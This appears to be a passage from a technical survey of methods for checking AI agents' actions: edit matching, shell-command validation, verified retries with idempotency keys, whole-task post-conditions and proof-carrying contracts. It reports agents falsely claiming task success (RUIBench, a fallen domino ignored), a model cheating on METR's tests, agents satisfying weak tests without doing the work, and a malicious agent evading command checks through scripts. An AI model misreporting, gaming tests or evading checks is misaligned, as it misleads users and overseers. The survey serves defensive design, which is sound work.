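Robust-Apply had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single-place edits correctly in changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. An agent can recover from a refusal by reading the file again, so the stricter rule makes sense when no later check would catch a wrong edit. Approximate matching may be the better choice if good tests run after every edit and cover the part of the file that a wrong edit would damage.

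Other developers accept much looser matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that tries nine matching methods, one after another. Two of them find a passage using the first and last lines of the quoted text, with similarity thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. These scores aren't directly comparable with Robust-Apply's, because the first and last lines also provide some evidence of a match, but the tool will accept some edits that a stricter one would reject.

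### Exact checks and a list of options for shell commands

Althoubi tested whether software could recognize an invalid shell command before it ran. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. The 1,986 valid commands are examples from tldr, a collection of short human-written guides to command-line tools. The rest are deliberately broken, with 1,986 in each of four groups: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, and an invalid short option such as `-q`.

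The software runs three checks. It uses `bash -n` to parse the command without executing it, uses `which` to look for the program, and compares the command's flags with a list taken from the program's help text and manual.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
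| All options, with abstention | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks are exact because they test the property that makes a command invalid. But the 50% follows from the benchmark's design. Two of the four equal groups contain the errors these checks look for, and Althoubi used the same two programs, `bash -n` and `which`, to confirm that those commands were invalid. Real errors won't fall into four equal groups, so the exact checks could catch far more or far less than half of them.

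Even exact checks have exceptions. `which` doesn't find aliases, the short names that users define for longer commands, and `bash -n` rejects a command that is still incomplete. Althoubi recommends abstaining in both cases.

The option check caused all 198 false alarms by flagging real options that the software had failed to find in the help text. For example, if the software's list included only `--color`, the check would flag the valid command `grep -rn --colour`. When the software finds no options for a tool, it abstains.

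In the last row of the table, the check also abstains on options with one dash and several letters, which are ambiguous because `-rn` can mean two options, `-r` and `-n`, or a single option called `rn`. Abstaining removed 59 of the 198 false alarms without lowering recall, but recall could not have fallen here because none of the broken commands had an error of this type. A real agent could easily make one, for example by typing `-nmae` instead of `-name` when using `find`, and the abstaining check would let it through.

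Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and warning when an option looks wrong. Once the software has stored a tool's options, all three checks take about 2.5 milliseconds.

The experiment measures how many invalid commands the software recognizes, but it doesn't measure how many would have failed silently. A missing program or broken syntax normally produces an error message when the command runs, as a missing import does. The edits provide stronger evidence about silent failure.

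### How often an alarm would be right

About 80% of the benchmark's commands are invalid, a higher share than any usable agent would produce. A check's precision is lower when errors are rare, as with the 1,000 refunds in the first section, so it would be lower in real use than on the benchmark.

If 2% of commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would include 20 invalid ones. The full option check would catch 95.8% of those, or about 19, but would also flag 10% of the 980 valid commands, or 98. Only 19 of its 117 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct, compared with 97.5% on the benchmark. This calculation applies the paper's published rates to a hypothetical 2% and is not Althoubi's own.

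In general, if b is the share of commands that are invalid, r is the recall and f is the share of valid commands that the check flags, then:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, 11.0% of the terminal commands that models wrote returned an error, which is a more realistic rate than 80%. That figure includes errors in the Python code the commands ran, so the share of invalid commands was probably lower. The table applies the formula to all three rates.

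| Checks | 80% invalid | 11% invalid | 2% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also long options | 99% | 80% | 39% |
| Also all options | 97% | 54% | 16% |
| All options, with abstention | 98% | 63% | 22% |

As errors become rare, false alarms make up a larger share of a check's alarms. The exact checks raise no false alarms, so only they keep their precision. This is a good reason to let them block commands and to limit the option check to warnings.

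*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same formula to alarms about computer break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in every 100,000 harmless entries, a third of its alarms would be false.

Each false alarm takes up a step, and a language model may replace a correct option with a worse one to satisfy the check, even if it doesn't tire of false alarms as people do.

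The 16% figure depends on the benchmark's false-alarm rate holding in real use, and it may not. In the benchmark for *StateMirror*, 5.8% of the actions without a false predicate set off a warning. At that rate, the 3,829 live actions would have produced about 220 false alarms, but there were at most four. The benchmark was harder because the researchers collected all its actions by searching for signs of failure. Althoubi's valid commands could be unusually hard too, since guides to a tool tend to demonstrate options that agents seldom need. The paper's only test on real model output used 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model. All were valid, so the test could not measure how many real errors the checks would catch.

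### Valid actions that are still wrong

These checks test whether an action can run as written, not whether it is the right action. If an agent proposes `rm -r reports` and the folder exists, the command passes because its syntax is correct, its program is real and its option is valid, even if the user wanted to keep the reports. Similarly, an edit can match exactly one passage and still introduce a bug. The `move` command in the Gemini CLI incident was also well formed and named a real program, so checking only its syntax and program name would not have stopped it.

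Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to get around the checks. The agent may be confused but isn't malicious, and the software that runs its actions does exactly what each action specifies. A malicious agent could easily evade the checks by putting a harmful operation in a script and running the script with a valid command. *StateMirror* reads scripts, but it leaves out any path that the code assembles at run time and checks only for missing files and names. For a malicious agent, Althoubi recommends a sandbox, which works whether or not the checks interpreted the command correctly.

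## Checking effects after timeouts, delays and partial writes

When an editing tool rejects an ambiguous edit, the agent gets an error and the file is unchanged. Over a network, an error is less informative. If an agent asks an email service to send a message and the connection times out, the service may never have received the request, or it may have sent the message and only the confirmation was lost. The agent therefore risks sending the message twice if it tries again and leaving it unsent if it gives up.

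Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by its action, its reply, and the state of the outside system before and after the call. They call a tool atomic if its reply always reports the change of state correctly. Many real tools aren't atomic, so a check on the reply, such as *ToolGate*'s, can't establish what happened. They propose a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and its tools that reads the outside system's state directly when a reply is unclear.

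### Four failure modes

The wrapper's test uses two tasks. The agent activates a customer by creating a record, setting its status to active and sending exactly one welcome message. It records an invoice by updating a row, creating a matching record and setting that record's status to RECORDED.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server acts, but its reply doesn't arrive in time | The message goes out and the agent gets a timeout |
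| Delayed visibility | The action works, but reads show the old state for a while | The list of sent messages doesn't include the new one yet |
| Partial success | Only some of the effects occur | The invoice row exists but has no amount |
| Stale conflict | Somebody else changes the data after the agent reads it, so the action fails | A clerk edits the invoice just before the agent's update arrives |

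Delayed visibility is common in systems that keep several copies of their data, because a write takes time to reach every copy.

### Verifying before retrying

For each action, the wrapper needs a verifier, which is code that tests the action's post-condition on the current state. The verifier returns true or false, or unknown if the state is inconclusive, for example because a recent write may not be visible yet.

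The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key to each request. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once, and the key lets a server treat a repeated request this way. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in the first version of the payment company's API. The server saves its reply to the first request with a given key, then returns that reply to any repeat with the same parameters. If the parameters differ, it returns an error.

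Put into plain words, the printed algorithm is:

```
send the request with key k
repeat up to N times:
    read the reply
    success           → return success
    definite failure  → return failure
    ambiguous         → wait, then run the verifier
        true          → return success
        unknown       → go round again
        false         → send the request again with key k
return failure
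```

Suppose the email service sends the welcome message, but its confirmation gets lost.

| Step | Agent that simply retries | Agent with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| First call | The message goes out, the call times out | The message goes out, the call times out |
| Next step | Sends the message again | Waits, then looks for a welcome message to this customer |
| Verdict | No check | true, one message found |
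| Result | Two messages | One message, and the wrapper returns success |

If the service had never received the request, the verifier would have found no message and returned false, and the wrapper would have sent the request again.

### Why it isn't enough that a record exists

The wrapper can only be as good as its post-conditions. The table shows how three possible post-conditions apply to a 400-dollar invoice. The second comes from the paper by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues.

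| State after the calls | A row exists | The row has the right invoice number and amount | Also, the record is marked RECORDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row | false | false | false |
| A row with no amount | **true** | false | false |
| A correct row, but the record isn't marked | **true** | **true** | false |
| Everything in place | true | true | true |

A half-finished write passes a check that only tests whether the row exists. The printed condition rejects the row with no amount, but it does not check for the status that the task requires.

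The printed condition for the customer task has a bigger gap. It requires an active status and an activation time, but not that the welcome message was sent. If the agent sets the status before it sends the message, the condition is already true when sending starts, so a verifier that checks it after a timeout would return true even if the message never went out. A condition is useful after a timeout only if it is false before the call and only the call's own effect can make it true.

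The check "exactly one message exists" can also be too strict if it counts old messages. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) reports such a case from a system in which agents build software. A test expected one event in a log and found three, because nobody had cleared the events from earlier checks. The code was correct, so no change to it could have made the test pass. Comparing the log with a snapshot taken before the call, like `old` in the refund contract, would have solved this.

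A verdict of false also doesn't distinguish between an action that had no effect and one that had only part of its effect. If the invoice row exists without an amount, sending the whole request again may create a second row. If the request has an idempotency key, the first version of Stripe's API would return the saved reply and leave the amount missing, while the second version tries to complete partially failed work. If the server doesn't do this, the agent has to find out which part is missing and write only that.

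### Results of 300 simulated runs

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent that simply retries. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, in a simulated environment with three fault levels. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, and the other faults also became more common at each higher level. Each combination of task, level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

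| Task | Faults | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

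The duplicate columns give the share of runs in which the agent repeated an effect that should occur only once. The wrapper reduced this share in every row. The paper calls the reduction significant in all settings, but its p-values for the customer task at low and medium faults are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The rise in task success is significant only for the customer task at high faults.

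The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt instructed it to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. So the experiment shows how harmful blind retries are, but not how often an agent would make them without that instruction.

A separate experiment on the customer task at medium faults compared three versions.

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
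| Retry without verifying | 58% | 42% |
| Verify, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Verify, and retry if the verdict is false | 72% | 28% |

These figures are approximate, and the settings differed from those of the main experiment. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from verifying. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so the eight-point difference between the last two versions may be due to chance.

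The duplicates in the middle row are odd, because that version of the wrapper never sends a request twice. The paper doesn't explain them. The model may have called the tool again after the wrapper reported a failure.

### Replies that the algorithm doesn't check

The printed algorithm runs the verifier only when a reply is ambiguous. If the server writes the invoice row without the amount and reports success, the algorithm returns success without running the verifier. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include this case in their description of partial success, so the algorithm appears to miss one of the four failures it is meant to handle.

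This weakness doesn't appear in the results. At the high fault level, the chance of a partial write was 15%, yet the wrapped agent completed all 25 invoice runs. If even one write per run had carried that risk and nothing had repaired the damage, the chance of 25 successes would have been 0.85²⁵, or about 2%. Perhaps the simulator reported partial writes as errors, or the program did more checking than the printed version. Also running the verifier after a reported success would fix the weakness but add one read per write.

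The algorithm also accepts a definite failure without checking, which is risky because an error can look like a definite failure when the outcome is uncertain. For example, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 error as unknown, because the operation may have taken effect.

An agent can misinterpret a correct rejection. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a tool for changing a case's state, where the server enforces the pre-condition that the case is still in an expected earlier state. When simple agents without keys repeated a request after a lost reply, the server rejected every repeat because the first request had already changed the state. This prevented duplicates, whereas repeated alerts and ticket updates all went through. However, the algorithm printed in the paper would treat the rejection as a definite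 failure and report that the change had not happened.

### After the last retry

Suppose the email service never received the first request. The wrapper gets a timeout, waits, finds no message and sends the request again, this time successfully. The experiments allowed one retry (N = 1), so the loop ends and the algorithm returns "failure" without reading the second reply, although the customer has the message. With one retry, the algorithm also returns "failure" after an unknown verdict, without checking again.

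The model may respond to the reported failure by calling the tool again. The algorithm sends the request first and verifies afterwards, so the idempotency key is then the only protection against a second message.

A better version would read the last reply and run the verifier again before returning a result. It would also need to be able to return "unknown", because "failure" encourages a retry. Stripe recommends retrying an unresolved payment only within 24 hours of the original request. After that, developers should look up what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

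### When a retry gets a new key

The wrapper computes its key as follows:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code that changes if any input changes. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is a fixed interval of clock time, such as one minute. The bucket lets the agent deliberately send the same payload again later.

If time buckets last one minute, a request at 10:00:58 and a repeat at 10:01:03 get different keys, and the server treats the repeat as a new request. The printed algorithm avoids this within one wrapped call because it receives the key once and reuses it. The problem can still arise when the model itself repeats the call after a reported failure, because the wrapper presumably computes a new key. The payload can also change if the model rewords the welcome message.

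If a request arrives at a random moment and is repeated d seconds later, the repeat falls into a new time bucket with probability d/B, where B is the bucket length in seconds and d is smaller than B. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a case from 1 May 2026 in which a service started a job, but a proxy in front of it returned an error, and the sender repeated the identical request eight seconds later. With fixed 30-second buckets, such a repeat would get a new key in 8/30, or 27%, of cases. The developers instead used a sliding window, which recognizes any repeat within 30 seconds.

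A longer window catches later accidental repeats but also blocks more intentional ones. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, derives the key from chosen input fields and keeps it for 24 hours by default. A user who wants a second identical ticket that afternoon would get the first one back. Servers also keep keys for different lengths of time. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a 30-minute window, while Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours.

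It is safer to create the key once for each intended operation, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every repeat, as Stripe advises for programs that may restart between attempts. Developers can't always do this in advance for agents. Shaikh and colleagues point out that their agents choose operations while running, so the code has no place where a developer could attach a key. The harness would have to detect when two calls serve the same purpose.

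### Reading too early

Suppose the list of sent messages can lag by two minutes, and the verifier reads it after five seconds. It finds no welcome message and returns false. This false alarm causes the wrapper to send the message again. The verifier should return unknown until the two minutes have passed.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services. When a write had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, agents that read the state before repeating the write caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases if reads could lag, compared with 0.8% if reads were always current.

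Waiting for the read to catch up doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three situations that look the same to an agent that gets a timeout and then finds nothing when it checks. The table shows how many messages the customer receives in each.

| The first request | Repeat with the same key | Repeat with a new key | Don't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
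| Failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is still running and will succeed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Succeeded, but the read is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only a repeat with the same key gives one message in every row, provided the server honors the key.

Li proves that verification alone can't achieve this. An agent that always completes its task must at some point repeat a first request that failed for good. If the request is merely slow, the agent sees exactly the same thing up to that point, so it repeats the request then too, and there are two messages once the slow request takes effect.

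The proof no longer applies if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request takes at most Δ seconds to take effect and reads lag by at most λ seconds, a check after Δ + λ seconds is reliable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule of waiting 120 seconds completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate, compared with 43% for a rule of waiting 60 seconds. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour completed 84% of tasks without a duplicate, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. When the services accepted keys and the harness attached them, the completion rate without duplicates was 94% and the average time was 1.5 simulated minutes.

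### Newer models and the wrapper

Li also rebuilt the rule of verifying before retrying without the keys and tested it on four recent models. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate.

| Model | No wrapper | Verify before retry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 20% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 27% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 40% | 35% |

The strongest models gained nothing, because they usually read the state before repeating a write already. In Li's main experiment, six leading models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of cases where the confirmation was lost, but in 56% where the request was still running and 74% where the network had delivered a request twice. The agent gets no error when a request is delivered twice, so nothing prompts it or the wrapper to check.

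Being able to check a write can make agents too confident. When a write had no key, agents caused duplicates in 28% to 31% of cases if they could read it back, but in only 13% if the service offered no way to do so. When they couldn't read it back, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

When Li let every non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys themselves in 98% of the runs with faults. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second.

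With keys alone, an agent can avoid duplicates but can't tell whether the action happened. In Xu's experiment, a system with keys and a log of its actions caused no duplicates after crashes. In 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the system determined the outcome every time if it was allowed to consult the server afterwards and never if it wasn't, although the trials reused a small set of constructed cases. The full system, which also kept tamper-evident records, completed about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version.

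## Checking whether the whole task was done

A verifier can check whether an email was sent or an invoice row exists. But the user usually wants a result that takes more than one call, and an agent can get every call right without achieving that result.

Suppose a customer of the online shop receives a broken 30-dollar lamp and a broken 20-dollar bowl, and asks for a refund for both. The agent refunds only the 30 dollars for the lamp, emails her that it has processed both refunds, and reports the request as done.

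| What the software checks | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The refund call | After: the refunded amount has risen by 30 and the balance has fallen by 30 | true |
| The email call | After: exactly one new message has gone to this customer | true |
| The missing second refund | No call, so no contract | no check |
| The whole request | After: the refunded amount has risen by 50 | **false** |

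The harness attaches contracts to calls, so no check fails when the agent omits a call it should have made. The checks can also pass when the agent refunds the right amount on the wrong order, or undoes an earlier step with a later one.

In Hoare's notation, the two calls chain together correctly:

{refunded = 0} refund 30 {refunded = 30}

{refunded = 30} send email {refunded = 30 and one new email}

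But the last post-condition doesn't imply the goal, "refunded = 50". An agent chooses its steps as it goes along, so the software has to test the goal when the agent stops. For that test, the software must take the snapshot for `old` at the start of the task instead of the start of the last call.

### Conditions on the outcome of a run

A condition on a whole run has to allow for several acceptable outcomes. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes contracts that list a class of such outcomes, which can include handing the case to a person or declining to decide because evidence is missing. The verdict on a run is pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate run counts as a failure if the rule concerns safety, but if the rule concerns quality, the run is excluded from the pass rate and reported separately. Song illustrates the method with worked examples and doesn't claim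 to have run a controlled experiment.

Song also distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. Suppose the goal is "no broken item on this order still awaits a refund". If the database times out and the software treats the missing reply as an empty list, the goal appears to be met. Under Song's rule, the agent would have to abstain or escalate and name the missing evidence.

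Sometimes the correct outcome is no change. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to update a record only if nobody else has changed it. If somebody has, the agent should stop. Wang therefore scores whether the run reached the requested state separately from whether the agent acted correctly under the task's rules, without unsafe effects along the way. A harness that tested only for the requested state would count a correct refusal as a failure, and the agent might then force the update through to pass the check.

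### Robots that report success after failing

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents report success on tasks they have failed. The benchmark has 30 tasks for robot arms, such as arranging blocks to match a drawing on a card or finding an egg under one of three pots. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of time or turns. A separate scorer then uses the objects' recorded positions to decide whether the task succeeded, and the agent never sees the result.

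These figures come from the simulated tasks.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 390 episodes per agent, of which Claude Code failed 117 and claimed success in 96 of those. Codex failed 110 and claimed success in 78. On these counts, both agents also claimed success in every episode that succeeded. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of all episodes and in 74% of those where it claimed success, so its claim adds little information. For Codex, the figures are 72% and 78%.

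When the agents falsely claimed success, they usually had images showing that the task had failed. Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images from each false claim to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context and asked whether the task had succeeded. On the 23 tasks where such images can show the outcome, this judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In one episode, Codex noted that a domino had fallen over while it was building a row, but still declared the task complete. The same model, given only the instructions and the final images, pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

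The researchers then added post-conditions to individual grasps and placements. The software tested these conditions using the robot's state and the cameras. They ran 60 episodes with each version. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Version | Tasks completed | Failed episodes | Failed episodes with a completion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
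| Failed actions reported to the agent | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

Reporting the failed actions changed the outcome of one episode. With automatic retries, the number of false claims rose to 15, and false claims fell as a share of failed tasks only because the agent failed more tasks. Only 2 of the 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. With so few episodes, the differences between the three versions could all be due to chance.

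This makes the share an awkward measure. In another comparison, Claude Code could issue one action at a time or write short programs that combined several. The programs raised the share of failed episodes with a false claim from 71.1% to 86.4%, but they also cut failures from 38 to 22, so false claims fell from 27 to 19.

The checks on single actions also made errors, agreeing with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements. Even perfect checks on single actions would still have missed some failures of the whole task. On a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spaces between them and wrongly declared the task complete. Each domino can stand exactly where the agent meant to put it and still be too far from the next one, and a check on a single placement won't catch this unless someone adds a condition on that distance.

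### Correcting false reports from tools

Wang tested a check on the requested result itself. Unlike a lost confirmation, which leaves an agent unsure what happened, a tool's reply in this experiment could report success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. The runs in each matched pair had the same task, model and fault, and differed only in whether the agent could check the post-condition against the real state. Wang then compared the agent's final claim with that state.

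Verification cut the rate of incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points over 144 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 18 to 38 points. The effect varied widely between the three models.

| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid the errors in this test. Verification may still be useful for it. An agent that reports "I could not confirm the change" has made no false claim, but the user still has to find out what happened, and a count of false claims doesn't include that work.

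Verification helped more when a tool had completed only part of a job but reported finishing all of it. In these cases it cut incorrect claims by 52 points, though this was measured on only 27 pairs. Wang introduced all the faults deliberately, so the figures show the effect of verification when a reply is false, but not how often that happens in practice.

A check may improve the final claim only when it tests the state that the claim is about, which would explain the results of both experiments. Wang's check tested that state and gave the agents information they lacked. The robot checks tested grasps and placements, while the claims concerned whole tasks, and the agents often had the relevant images already. The settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Relying on a cautious model also seems unwise. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from Wang's check, but GPT-6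 Astra, a later model from the same company, claimed success in most of its failed robot episodes.

### Tests that reject correct work

For coding agents, a test suite often already serves as a post-condition on the whole task. In SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports used in the *StateMirror* trial, the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs tests on the resulting state of the project, and the task counts as solved if they pass. These tests can be too strict or too weak, like a contract for a tool.

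OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-validated subset of an older one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives its size as 500 tasks and now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6%) that models often failed. Despite the earlier human review, at least 59.4% of those 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

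For example, a bug report might ask for an error when a user enters a negative age. If the original programmer's fix produced the message "age must be positive" and the test checks for those exact words, an agent that writes "age cannot be negative" fails the test even though it fixed the bug.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose 138 tasks that models tended to fail, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19%. The exact share is unknown, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may accept others.

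OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and solutions. An overly strict test therefore favors models that have memorized the original fix, rather than just adding noise to the scores. In the example above, a model that has memorized the fix will write the expected words and pass, while a model that works out its own fix will fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and found that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken too.

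These errors also matter outside benchmarks. If a harness lets a coding agent finish only when the tests pass, a test that is too strict will block a correct solution. The agent can then only give up or change correct code until it passes.

### Passing a test without doing the work

A weak condition misses more unfinished tasks once an agent tries to satisfy it. Suppose the shop's software treats a complaint as resolved when its ticket has the status "closed". The agent can satisfy this condition by paying the refund and then closing the ticket, or by just closing the ticket, which takes one step fewer. An agent that works towards the condition may stop as soon as the ticket is closed, even if it hasn't paid the refund.

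In general, the test T can pass in some states where the real goal G has not been met. An agent can reach these states by changing what the test reads, changing the test itself, or handling only the cases that the test covers. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when a model has learned to produce passing tests or is following an instruction to keep going until the tests pass.

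METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cases where the model had cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so passing a test was not enough to show ability on these tasks.

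One defense is to keep the test and the records it reads where the agent can't change them. Bai and colleagues withheld the scorer's verdict from the robot agents and searched each session for access to the benchmark's internal files. Another defense is to test more than the final state. Their scorer requires the agent to follow the task's rules throughout, so a robot can't solve the Tower of Hanoi by putting a large ring on a small one. It rejects an episode if an object moved faster than 6 meters per second or jumped more than 3 centimeters without contact, because a simulation fault could also produce the goal state.

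A disadvantage of hiding the test is that the agent can't use the false predicates to correct its work, as it can in *StateMirror*. But seeing them also lets the agent learn what it must change to pass. A developer could show the agent some of the tests and keep others for the final decision. A much higher pass rate on the visible tests would then suggest that the agent had fitted its work to them.

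### Making the goal a pre-condition of the closing call

In most of these examples, the agent ends the task by announcing that it is done, and it can do so without meeting any condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns the announcement into a tool call, `settle`, and makes the task's goal its pre-condition. The call has a real effect, such as releasing a payment, and a false claim of success does not produce that effect.

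Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. The goal is a confirmed hotel booking for each night and a granted visa. The family deposits 300 euros with the Airlock, the software that runs the agent and controls all its tools. The Airlock pays the agency when `settle` succeeds, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

Every call must come with a proof, written in a formal language, and the Airlock runs the call only if a small checking program accepts the proof. For `settle`, the agent has to prove this statement:

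```
for every state s in which the contract is running:
    if s matches what the agent can see
    and s obeys the contract's other rules
    then the goal is true in s
```

The agent therefore has to rule out every possible state in which the goal is false. If it can't see whether the consulate has granted the visa, the visa is granted in some possible states and not in others, so the agent can't prove that the goal has been met. The check then returns "unknown" and fails closed, blocking the payment.

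Checking a proof takes time, and a hotel may cancel in the meantime. The Airlock keeps running its own control routine while it checks, and the agent must prove that the goal will still hold after a stated number of the routine's steps. If more steps than that have passed by the time the Airlock accepts the proof, the call doesn't run. This addresses the gap between check and action described in the first section, as long as the model of the tools includes every change that can happen in that time.

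In the travel example, the proof for `settle` amounts to looking up the bookings and the visa in the records. An ordinary harness could make the same check without proofs whenever the agent calls a "finish" tool. Proofs are more useful when the condition must cover many possible outcomes. For instance, the family's travel budget is 2,000 euros including fees. Before each booking, the agent has to prove that the total will stay within budget for any fee within the model's limits.

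A finish tool with a pre-condition also needs an alternative for tasks that the agent can't complete. In the travel contract, the alternative is a refund, and the robot agents could give up. If passing the check is the only way to stop, an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around the check.

### What the proof guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a contract of this kind ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts because the starting conditions don't hold, it settles from a state where the goal is true, or it terminates under the agreed procedure. The theorem covers malicious agents as well as confused ones. It assumes that the proof checker is correct, the models of the tools include everything the tools can do, the Airlock's own control routine follows the contract, and the software runs as designed.

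All this concerns the recorded state. To conclude that the family really has a hotel and a visa, two more assumptions are necessary:

- Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world.
- Adequacy means that when the recorded goal is true, the outcome the parties wanted is true as well.

Fidelity depends on whether a record describes a past event or the current state. "The hotel confirmed the booking at 10:00" stays true if the hotel cancels at noon, but "the booking is confirmed" doesn't. If the goal uses the first kind of record, the agency can receive its 300 euros for a room that is no longer available. The guarantee also applies only to the moment when settlement starts, so a cancellation the next day doesn't violate it.

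The travel contract as printed can fail on adequacy. Its goal formula requires a hotel for each night but doesn't restrict where the hotels are, so three hotels in three distant towns would satisfy it. The table applies the contract to five situations. The first two come from the paper's example, and the others are hypothetical.

| Situation when the agent calls `settle` | Can the agent prove the goal? | Payment |
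|---|---|---|
| Three nights booked, visa pending | no | stays with the Airlock |
| Three nights booked, visa granted | yes | goes to the agency |
| Three nights booked, visa status hidden from the agent | no | stays with the Airlock |
| Three nights booked in three distant towns, visa granted | yes | **goes to the agency** |
| Visa granted, but the booking service recorded a booking that the hotel never received | yes | **goes to the agency** |

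The fourth row is a failure of adequacy and the fifth a failure of fidelity. In both, the proof is correct but the family doesn't get the trip it wanted. An agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy the goal is likely to find gaps like the one in the fourth row. The Airlock, however, prevents the agent from tampering with the check, because the agent can act only through the contract's tools and can't edit the records directly.

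### When a model judges part of the goal

Some conditions can't be written as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties to the contract appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, either a person or a specific model and prompt that both sides agree on when they sign. The expert's verdict counts as the truth for the purposes of the contract.

In the travel contract, a model rates hotels from photographs and reviews, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7. The rating is a condition on each booking, but a goal can also include a model's verdict. The proof then guarantees that the appointed model gave the required verdict and that the Airlock recorded it before paying, but not that the verdict is right. Every theorem would still hold if the model gave a dirty hotel an 8 because of flattering photographs.

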